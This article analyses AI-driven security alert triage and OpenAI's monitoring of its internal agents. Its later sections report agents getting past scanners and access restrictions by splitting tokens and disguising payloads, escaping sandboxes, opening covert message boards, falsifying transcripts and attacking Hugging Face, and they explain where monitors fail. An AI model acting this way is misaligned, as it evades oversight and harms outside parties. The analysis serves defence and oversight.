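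Supporters also point to attacks among the alerts that teams usually skip. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) describes an industry analysis of 25 million alerts, in which nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as low-severity or informational alerts. According to the article, an average organisation, with 450,000 alerts a year, therefore misses about 54 real threats. At a rate of 1%, that would be right only if the organisation had about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year, or 15 a day, and one with fewer incidents would miss fewer threats. In the same data, sorting by severity put about 99% of confirmed incidents in the higher categories.

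### Seventeen agents at Databricks

The security team at Databricks used to review low-severity alerts only when it had time, so it tried automated triage on those first. Shapton and colleagues initially put all the relevant alert data into one prompt and asked a model what to escalate. The model escalated half the alerts. Its general security knowledge did not cover what was normal for each alert source at Databricks.

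The team then built 17 agents, one for each alert source. Each agent has instructions for particular types of alert and a general prompt for the rest. The instructions for alerts about unusual access to cloud storage, for example, include guidance on how intruders explore an account. The agent handles a clear case with one call to the model. In an unclear case, it can search raw cloud logs, related alerts or login records over several steps, and a separate agent looks up suspicious addresses and domains.

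The largest improvements came from adding context, such as how often each type of alert had been false and which alerts the same user had triggered in the past six months. Several times, an agent escalated a weak alert because it was the user's third or fourth suspicious one. The team also found that models invent details when handling hashes (long strings that identify files) and random domain names, so the agents fetch these values from databases instead of recalling them.

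The new system escalated 3.2% of more than 18,000 alerts, or about 580, with a median triage time of 10.5 seconds. An escalated alert was roughly ten times as likely to be true as an alert with high or medium severity. Shapton and colleagues don't publish the precision of either group, but at most about 10% of the high- and medium-severity alerts can have been true, because ten times that share can't exceed 100%. If 2% of those alerts were true, about 80% of the agents' escalations would still be false.

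They also report saving 6,500 analyst hours in the first 30 days, about a month's work for 40 full-time analysts. The team probably would never have worked most of those hours, because it had never had time to read all of these alerts.

Before using a new prompt, the team tests it against the analysts' verdicts on escalated tickets. This can show that the new prompt would close a ticket about a real attack that an older prompt escalated, but it can't reveal attacks that both prompts miss. Analysts also see the agent's reasoning before they decide, which may influence their verdicts.

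The published results therefore don't show how many attacks the agents missed. The agents did not escalate about 17,400 alerts. If 1 in 1,000 of those was a real threat, they missed about 17, and if 1 in 100 was, they missed about 174. The drop in the escalation rate from 50% to 3.2% doesn't show which figure is closer, since an agent that closed every alert would have a rate of zero.

Shapton and colleagues say that agents now review every low-severity alert, but fixed rules close many before a model reads them. When a batch of alerts reaches its spending limit, the system marks the rest as skipped. An attacker might be able to exhaust the budget by setting off many easily triggered alerts.

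### Tests on labelled alerts

Tests with known answers can measure what Databricks could not. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, and selected 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. They tried five common ways of organising an investigation, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each investigation started from one alert, and the model had to decide what to search for in the logs.

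The table compares these methods with AIDA, the researchers' own system, which requires more evidence before it closes an alert. Some figures are calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Attack alerts missed | Share of all alerts sent to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Three investigations and a majority vote | 54% | 8.5% |
| Step-by-step searching | 52% | 10% |
| One pass with up to three searches | 40% | 11% |
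| Investigation, then checking questions | 70% | 11% |
| Investigation, then self-review | 51% | 14% |
| AIDA | 3% | 18.4% |
| A perfect reader | 0% | 18.0% |

The method that sent analysts the fewest alerts missed more than half of the attack alerts. The attack produced 18% of all alerts, so any method that sent analysts fewer than 18% was certain to miss some attack alerts.

Many misses followed searches that found nothing. The model closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its step-by-step searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. A search may find nothing because nothing happened or because the model chose the wrong time window or computer. Antipov similarly argues that missing logs can't prove that a suspicious program never contacted an outside server.

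Asking the model to reconsider its decisions made it less accurate. Self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones wrong, while the checking questions corrected 25 and turned 132 wrong. Most of the reversals in self-review happened without any new evidence.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models have done better on other tests. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compared several models on two sets of alerts. In the first set, GPT-5 recognised 48 of 50 real attacks and raised no false alarms on 50 harmless alerts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 attacks but wrongly flagged 4 harmless alerts. These models had an easier task, though. According to Tsegai and colleagues, each alert came with a recording of the relevant network traffic, so the models didn't have to find the evidence themselves.

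The second set contained only 5 attacks and 30 harmless alerts. Both models caught 4 of the 5 attacks, which is consistent with a true recall of about 28% to 99%. Some tests are even smaller. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports 100% recall for a model and 75% for fixed rules on six invented alerts, a difference of one alert.

A larger test, *SIR-Bench* (2026), ran an agent ten times on 794 alerts. On average, it missed 14 of 475 true alerts (3%) and escalated 85 of 319 harmless ones (27%). If only 1% of a company's alerts were true, this agent would filter out nearly three-quarters of all alerts, but about 96% of the alerts it escalated would still be harmless. The comparison with human analysts, who supposedly catch 85 to 90% of true alerts, uses general operational data rather than results from people reading the same alerts.

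Dividing the work among specialised agents seems to reduce false alarms, as it did at Databricks. *CORTEX* (2025) also found fewer false positives with several agents than with one.

### Vendors' figures

Companies that sell automated triage usually publish how much work it removes or how often analysts agree with it. Stellar Cyber's customer trials are typical. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports that the software closed 8,047 alerts as false positives, or 64% of its verdicts, and escalated another 1,875. Analysts agreed with 99.7% of its verdicts.

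These counts imply about 12,600 verdicts, although Stellar Cyber says it evaluated 138,475 alerts. *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (Help Net Security, 2026) applies the 64% to all 138,475, which would mean nearly 89,000 closures and contradicts the counts.

Even an accurate agreement rate is a poor measure of missed attacks. Disagreement on 0.3% of 12,600 verdicts would be about 38 alerts. If the software escalated all 38 and the analysts thought them harmless, it missed no threats that the analysts recognised, but if it closed all 38 and they were real threats, it missed about 2% of the threats. Agreement is also weaker evidence if analysts saw the software's verdict before giving their own.

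The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) gave analysts simulated investigations with and without Dropzone AI's product. Dropzone AI reports that accuracy was 22 to 29% higher with the product. The analysts still made the decisions, so the result supports giving them an AI assistant but not closing alerts without them.

Keven Knight, who runs the security company Talion, objects that shortening the queue only moves the decision about an alert to an earlier stage, where people may be unable to see how the software made it. In Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero*, automatic closure is off by default, and customers who turn it on set the confidence threshold above which it applies. Elastic advises customers to compare the model's notes with their analysts' decisions before they turn it on.

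### When analysts see the AI's verdict

An analyst can correct a false alarm, but nobody usually reviews an alert that the model wrongly closes. A company could ask people to confirm every closure, though this works only if they disagree with the model when it is wrong.

Antipov's article opens by claiming that analysts missed three times as many attacks after an AI verdict of "safe" as they did without AI. The figure probably comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, whose results match it. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 professional analysts 25 emails each that Microsoft employees had reported as suspected phishing, and asked them to judge each email malicious or harmless. One group of 52 worked without AI, and another of 56 saw the AI's verdicts and its reasons. A third group saw the emails in the AI's order but not its verdicts.

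The AI made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created some. He changed the verdict on some malicious emails to harmless and attached a plausible explanation taken from a harmless email. Each queue contained one such error and one harmless email marked as malicious. Analysts in the AI group knew that about 5% of the "harmless" verdicts were wrong. All analysts earned more for accuracy and speed.

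| Type of email | Analysts wrong with AI | Analysts wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, AI correct | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, AI correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, AI says malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, AI says harmless | 46% | 17% |

In the last row, about 26 of 56 analysts missed the malicious email when they saw the AI's verdict, compared with about 9 of 52 when they didn't. That is 2.7 times the miss rate, though with numbers this small the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 5. This result applies only to emails that the AI got wrong. When the AI was right, its verdicts helped analysts, especially with harmless emails. The small differences in the first and third rows could be due to chance.

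The trial has other limits besides its invented errors. An AI's real mistakes may involve emails that also look harmless to people, and analysts would then miss many of them even without a verdict. The AI group also saw most malicious emails first and the wrongly cleared one later, while the group without AI saw everything in random order. The order could explain some of the effect. The third group's results could have settled this, but Bono doesn't give its error rate for these emails. He also works for Microsoft, which makes the product.

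Bono concludes that analysts should see only the emails the AI classifies as malicious, because they mostly agree with it when it classifies an email as harmless. Microsoft's product already closes the emails classified as harmless. On the trial's assumptions, analysts who worked this way would find 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without AI. On the original emails, where the AI made no errors, they would find 6.5 times as many.

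This conclusion seems too strong. Analysts in the AI group still caught 54% of the wrongly cleared emails, while automatic closure catches none. They spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email (Bono gives the unit as seconds, but the times add up only in minutes). Reading the 20 emails that the AI had cleared would take about 36 minutes, so finding each malicious email this way would take 67 minutes, or about $100 of work at $90 an hour. A company may well pay that to stop an email that could lead to a break-in.

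The effect is consistent with earlier research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies in aviation and task monitoring found that people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. Direct evidence about security analysts is limited. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how different confidence signals affect analysts' decisions. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), two-thirds of surveyed practitioners said AI had misdirected them at least once in the past year.

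Analysts in one working SOC challenged their AI assistant. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes seven tickets that the assistant called malicious and the analysts closed as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which had connected a computer to a piece of malware because the alert's background notes mentioned that malware. On another ticket, the assistant invented a suspicious web address, and somebody caught the mistake. These cases all concern false alarms, so they don't show whether analysts would notice an attack that the assistant had called benign.

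### Shared blind spots

A triage model might catch harmful runs that the detector misses if both read every run and the company investigates when either raises an alarm. If each misses 10% of harmful runs and their errors are independent, both miss only 1% (10% × 10%). In a cascade, the triage model can't catch the detector's misses because it reads only the runs the detector flagged.

Similar models probably find the same cases difficult, though. Both might accept a false note in a file saying the security team has approved an action. In the following example, each model still misses 100 of 1,000 harmful runs, but 80 of those runs are hard for both.

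| Harmful runs | Number | Missed by detector | Missed by triage model | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for both models | 80 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Other | 920 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 47 |

Within each row, the errors are independent. Each model misses 75% of the 80 hard runs, so both miss 75% × 75% of them, which is 45. Overall, 4.7% of harmful runs get past both models, nearly five times as many as the simple multiplication gives.

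In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, all five methods missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. Multiplying their miss rates predicts about 9, if their misses were independent. The methods shared the same model and search tools, so some overlap is unsurprising. Escalating every alert that at least one method escalated would still have sent analysts 88% of the attack alerts, compared with 60% for the best single method, along with 14% of the harmless ones.

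Using models from different developers might reduce the overlap in what they miss, but the models can still share training data or lack access to the same log. At a laboratory such as OpenAI, which also has agents investigate alerts, the monitored agent and its monitors may be closely related models. The company has to measure how often its monitors miss the same attacks, because this can't be calculated from each monitor's separate miss rate.

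### Checking closed alerts

The most direct check is to have people re-examine a random sample of closed alerts. If a share m of the closed alerts are true, a sample of n contains none of them with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m) ≈ 3/m

Detecting a rate of 1 missed attack in 1,000 closed alerts requires a sample of 2,995, which takes about 500 hours to review at ten minutes each. Given the results of Bono's trial, reviewers should not see the model's verdict. They will also miss some attacks. If they miss 17%, as the analysts without AI did in the last row of his table, the sample has to grow to about 3,600.

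A model can be useless even if only 1 in 1,000 of its closures is wrong. The fleet of a million runs produces 10,009 alerts a day, of which 9 are true. A model that closed every alert would be wrong in 0.9 of every 1,000 closures. To show that a model closes no more than one true alert in ten, the company would have to rule out a wrong-closure rate of about 1 in 11,000. That requires a sample of about 33,000 alerts and 5,500 hours of review.

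Sampling some closures more heavily can reduce this work. Across the five methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested, about 18% of closures were wrong when the searches had found nothing, compared with 9% of other closures. Reviewers would find more misses per hour by concentrating on the first group, but the company must then correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall rate of misses.

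Testing with planted attacks takes far fewer cases because the tester already knows the answer. If a model escalates all of 59 planted attacks, the company can be 95% confident that the model misses less than 5% of similar attacks. The result doesn't extend to attacks the testers didn't think of, and a planted case may look different from a real one. Staff must also prepare the cases and make sure nobody shuts down a real system in response. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, recommends testing AI agents before allowing them to close alerts, and cites 3CX's dismissal of a true alert as a warning against hasty verdicts.

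A company can also make alerts harder to close. In AIDA, one agent searches the logs and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The system can close an alert only if it has evidence of a harmless explanation or has completed a sufficiently thorough search, and an empty search alone isn't enough. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts and cost about seven times as much per alert as the cheapest of the five methods compared.

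The extra agents don't seem to have reduced the misses. The third agent overturned 31 proposals, all for false alarms, and never overturned a proposal to close a real attack. In a smaller test of 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system, 92.6%, with less than a fifth of the computing. The benefit probably comes mostly from how the first agent searches and from treating an empty result as inconclusive.

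The test was also easier than the poor results of the other methods suggest. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. AIDA missed all three alerts about service scans and one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator rights. The researchers had also used other alerts from the same recording to adjust AIDA's instructions. With the same instructions, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording and raised 2 false alarms.

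## OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents up to July 2026

Around October 2025, OpenAI began using a language model to review the work of the coding agents its employees use. These agents can read the documentation and code behind some of the company's safeguards, and can sometimes try to change those safeguards. A misbehaving agent could therefore weaken the safeguards meant to catch it.

### The monitor disclosed in March 2026

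OpenAI publicly described its monitoring system in March 2026. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the system covers coding agents in standard internal deployments. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from custom or local setups, is outside its coverage.

GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews the whole conversation, including the user's and developer's instructions and the agent's replies, tool calls, tool results and chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It checks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with the company's security and compliance rules, then assigns a category and a severity level. Staff read only the conversations that look problematic, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they see.

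The monitor reviews a run within 30 minutes of its end, so a violation early in a long run may go unreviewed for hours. If an agent works for 20 hours and breaks a rule in the second hour, for example, the review may come more than 18 hours later.

One alert concerned an agent that received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and built a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong, then switched to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour. Rewording the instructions made such incidents less frequent but did not end them.

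### What 1,000 alerts can show

About 1,000 of the tens of millions of runs reviewed in the first five months triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them in deliberate tests by staff. Outside tests, no run triggered a highest-severity alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as scheming, where an agent covertly pursues its own goal.

If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million runs, between 0.001% and 0.005% of runs raised a moderate alert, or one in every 20,000 to 90,000. There were about seven of these alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate each one properly.

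Like Salesforce's 30 alerts a day, the flag rate is almost useless for estimating recall. If 20,000 of 20 million runs deserved a moderate alert, for example, the monitor caught at most 5% of them. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure the miss rate on real traffic with confidence.

The absence of highest-level alerts is similarly ambiguous. It would show that scheming runs are extremely rare if the monitor detected every one, but a monitor that detects only 1% of them would still have about a 5% chance of raising no alert across 300 such runs (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

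OpenAI's evidence for good recall is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that nobody had reported. The strength of the first result depends on the number of reports. If there were 60, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the monitor misses less than 5% of similar cases, but with ten, the limit would be 26%. The reported cases were probably also easy for the monitor to recognise, because employees report behaviour conspicuous enough to notice.

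The other evidence is a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. The monitor scored perfectly, though OpenAI concedes the test is easier than real deployments in several respects. Neither result rules out blind spots that the monitor and the agent can share when they are closely related models.

### Judging a run as a sequence of actions

The "Access is denied" case shows why checking actions one at a time can fail. The March monitor read the whole run, so it could detect the pattern, but only after the run had ended. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a monitor that follows the sequence of actions while the agent is still working.

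OpenAI built this monitoring system after problems with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, which the company uses for chat. The task's instructions asked participants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and then posted its results on GitHub.

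In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together later, so the scanner never received the whole token. It wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

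Weak signs of a violation can add up. Suppose that an agent works around a rule in one run in 10,000, and that each of five different odd steps is three times as common in those runs as in honest ones. Seeing one of these steps raises the probability of a violation to about 0.03%. If the steps are independent, seeing all five multiplies the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raises the probability to about 2.4%. At the 0.05% review threshold from the earlier example of a million runs, the five steps together would justify a review, though none would alone. The real increase is probably smaller, because an honest agent that is stuck may also take several odd steps in a row.

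The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The user knows the task and may recognise an innocent explanation faster than a security analyst would. But the user also wants the task finished, and so may approve too readily.

Repeated checks also cause more false pauses on long runs. If a monitor checks every ten minutes and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 13% of harmless 24-hour runs will be paused at least once, or fewer if errors cluster. OpenAI says the first version of its monitor was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions, but it gives no rates.

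OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model started another coding agent with permission checks turned off, using the "yolo" option, which Fishbein considers a security risk. In another, it explored machines it had no good reason to enter and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees.

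The third published miss was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI seems to have rated this case partly by its outcome, since a rating based on what the model attempted could well have been higher.

OpenAI restored limited access to the model and reported no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since. On the day it published that report, its security staff discovered that other agents had probably attacked an outside company.

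### Signals before and after the Hugging Face attack

The company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. But the agents could download software packages from a shared internal server that ran a program called Artifactory. They learned to leave messages for one another on this server and to reach the internet through it.

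Almost all public information about OpenAI's alerts and decisions comes from its own technical report, published on 26 August. According to the report, the first message on the agents' improvised message board dates from 12 May, when an agent asked others to upload a file it lacked. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission.

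On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a search for network services that a program could connect to. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the Artifactory server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before the alert. The agents first ran their own code on it two days after the alert.

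Heavy activity by the agents caused an outage on the server late on 4 July. An alert the next day led to a second investigation, and this time responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used to gain control. It then rebuilt the server, which also erased the message board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

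The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. The agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week afterwards. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

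The alert that led to containment came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned unusual requests to the account and permission systems in OpenAI's own network, where agents were by then carrying out a separate intrusion. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

At first nobody connected this activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. OpenAI learned from this that it was responsible, according to a timeline that Willison, a software developer, compiled from a talk by OpenAI staff.

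The table shows how much time each signal left. The dates for the late-May sighting are approximate.

| Signal | Time until the attack on Hugging Face began | Time until OpenAI began stopping the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff saw unusual agent activity, late May | about 46 days | about 54 days |
| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | 14 days | 22 days |
| Alert after the outage, 5 July | 6 days | 14 days |
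| Account and permission alert, 19 July | 8 days too late | 5.5 hours |

### The evaluations had no such monitor

The monitor OpenAI had disclosed in March could not catch any of this because nobody had applied it to these evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), monitors that read chains of thought covered many of the company's main training runs and a "significant majority" of internal coding use. A "significant majority" sounds like less than the 99.9% implied in March, although the earlier figure may have counted only standard deployments.

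High coverage of ordinary traffic can coexist with poor coverage of harmful runs:

overall recall = (share of harmful runs that the monitor covers) × (recall on those runs)

If a monitor with 95% recall covers 90% of all runs, but half of the harmful runs are in the other 10%, the company catches only 47.5% of the harmful runs.

Trouble was likely on ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI also let agents put far more effort into them than its public products allow. The longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there.

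Harmful runs were not rare in this evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study risks from AI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 40,000, about 3% used the board. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would then have a precision of about 74%, compared with 0.09% in the earlier example of a million runs with ten harmful ones.

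That false positive rate may be too optimistic for a cybersecurity test, because an honest agent in ExploitGym also tries to break into something. If the detector wrongly flagged half of the honest runs, its precision would fall to about 5%. OpenAI says its safeguards for customers would have flagged the models' answers in the evaluation as unsafe, but those safeguards exist to block dangerous cybersecurity work, so they would presumably flag honest solutions too. A useful monitor has to recognise when an agent attacks something other than its assigned target.

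Some violations, such as an internet connection from a sandbox that isn't supposed to have one, are easier to recognise because flagging them doesn't require judging the agent's intentions. OpenAI claims that its newer chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had falsified small parts, for example by making it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The agents also described these deceptions openly in their chains of thought, so a monitor that read those could have noticed them.

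### A true alert with a familiar explanation

The port sweep on 27 June set off an alert, and responders correctly identified its source. OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. They probably treated the alert as a benign positive, because the evaluation asks agents to attack software.

The evaluation explained why an agent might look for weaknesses, but not why agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages and moving through the network. To classify an alert as benign, an analyst needs to know that somebody permitted the activity, not just which test caused it.

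An on-call responder may hesitate to stop colleagues' work because of an ambiguous alert, so it can help to decide in advance when to do so. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends that companies define when unexpected agent behaviour becomes an incident. IANS, a cybersecurity advisory firm, lists scanning, unauthorised access and attempts to bypass controls as possible triggers, each with a planned response. Under such a rule, the port sweep alone could have been enough reason to isolate the agents. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff must pause activity when they can't quickly show that a severe alert is false.

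### What the incident leaders didn't know

The investigation in early July could have corrected the decision of 27 June. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. A team had seen the board in use in late May, and responders had found it again in June.

Without that knowledge, the leaders saw what looked like a compromised server and responded reasonably to that problem. OpenAI repaired the known weaknesses within two days and reported the main one to the software's developer. But the repairs did not change the agents, which returned to the same difficult tasks and soon found another, previously unknown weakness. Some of the models taking the test had been in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI later concluded that training had reinforced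 their use of improvised channels.

OpenAI says coordination was poor partly because unexpected agent behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incidents and can require several specialist teams to understand. A security team may treat the behaviour as an intrusion to fix, while a team that studies model behaviour may expect the model to do it again after the fix.

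The team needed to review the signals together, as it would the steps of a long run. Each had a plausible explanation by itself, but the late-May sighting, the port sweep and the outage together showed that agents kept finding ways around their restrictions, often through the same server. For this reason, IANS recommends linking activity across runs. Software that groups alerts would still have missed the late-May sighting unless the team had entered it in the alert system.

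When OpenAI searched the training logs after the attack, it also found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. The company had used hindsight to improve its monitor for this search, so an earlier search might have found less.

### The argument about hindsight

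OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly in how much blame it accepts. The technical report says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says they "should have". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the first wording as careful. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

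Jake Williams, an outside expert who commented for IANS, calls the failure "nothing short of negligence". He argues that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the Artifactory server but didn't add the monitoring needed to detect further attempts. Jessica Hebenstreit, another expert, welcomes the report's publication but thinks it makes OpenAI look worse. She also criticises the company for telling other defenders to learn from the incident without saying what they should do.

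The appeal to hindsight has some merit for the earliest signals. In late May, few people would have predicted that notes on a package server would lead to an attack on another company. The decision of 27 June would also be easier to understand if similar evaluations had often set off harmless alerts. The technical report doesn't include a count of such alerts, and Wijk and colleagues can't say whether they were common, because their investigation excluded how OpenAI handled the incident.

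The restart on 7 July is much harder to excuse as a mistake visible only in hindsight. By then, responders had confirmed that someone had taken control of the server, and others at the company knew that agents had been using it to communicate. The need to monitor the server more closely was clear even without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face. The repairs listed in the technical report for 5 and 6 July removed credentials and restricted requests, but did not include new monitoring of the agents. Williams's criticism therefore seems fair for this period.

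More precise alerts alone would not have prevented the attack. The three alerts that OpenAI describes, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, were all true positives. A detector that never raised a false alarm would have produced the same port-sweep alert, and the on-call staff could have made the same decision. Fewer false alarms from other evaluations might have made them take it more seriously. But greater precision would not have helped with the evaluations that the chain-of-thought monitor didn't cover, or with the late-May sighting, which came from staff and never reached the people who approved the restart.

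## Layered monitoring at AI laboratories since August 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring to the kind of work it had not been monitoring. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it now required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) For GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that might be capable of serious cyberattacks, the requirement covered every use with tools.

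By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring all training runs, evaluations and tool use for models at least as capable as Astra. It also monitored all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and most work by models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) made the broader claim that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

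### Four automated layers

The March 2026 monitor used one model to read whole conversations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the cascade that succeeded it. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from the developers' intentions, such as deceiving a user or acting without permission. The details below come mostly from NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*.

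| Layer | What it reads | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activity at every token | Everything the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Signs of deception, unauthorised actions or manipulated evaluations |
| 2: investigating agent | The agent's full history, the purpose of the task and the results of code it runs to check evidence | Cases for layer 3, or alerts for responders where there is no layer 3 |
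| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, system records and past incidents, together with the transcript | Cases that need a person |

OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible, which causes more false alarms. It adds the random 5% because it is still assessing whether probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. It sends Codex traffic and the training of the most capable models directly to the reviewing model, without using the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which could mean that they miss too much of this traffic or flag too much of it to save any work.

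For traffic that skips the probes, the reviewing model runs after every turn and each time an agent condenses its history to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. This would remove a weakness of the March monitor, which could leave an early violation unreviewed until the agent stopped working.

The investigating agent can look up what an evaluation was supposed to test. In June, responders had a plausible explanation for the port sweep, because agents in a cybersecurity test are expected to attack software. An investigator that has access to the limits of the test can check whether the agent stayed within them. OpenAI uses one investigator for security, which looks for incidents that somebody may have to stop, and another for alignment, which collects behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

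Layer 3 covers only sensitive work, such as training, evaluations and internal Codex use. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the agent's own record. Some agents in the July attack falsified small parts of their transcripts, but a network log would still show a connection that the transcript left out.

### How the layers reduce false alarms

OpenAI's published target in August was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. According to NDTV Profit, high-priority alerts now typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, if paging is on. Neither interval includes the time before the first check. If the reviewing model checks every 30 minutes, an average of 15 minutes passes before it reads an action, and a person might receive the alert up to 45 minutes after the action.

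Neither NDTV Profit nor Diario TI reports how many alerts each layer raises, or any layer's precision or recall, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI's text contains no numerical detection rates. False alarms still prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for all workloads.

The next table uses invented rates to show what such a cascade could achieve for a million runs a day, ten of them harmful.

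| Stage | Harmless runs left | Harmful runs left |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 999,990 | 10 |
| Probes flag 10% of harmless and 95% of harmful runs; 5% of the rest join them | 145,000 | 9.5 |
| Reviewing model keeps 1% and 90% | 1,450 | 8.6 |
| Investigating agent keeps 2% and 90% | 29 | 7.7 |
| Automated investigation keeps 20% and 95% | 6 | 7.3 |

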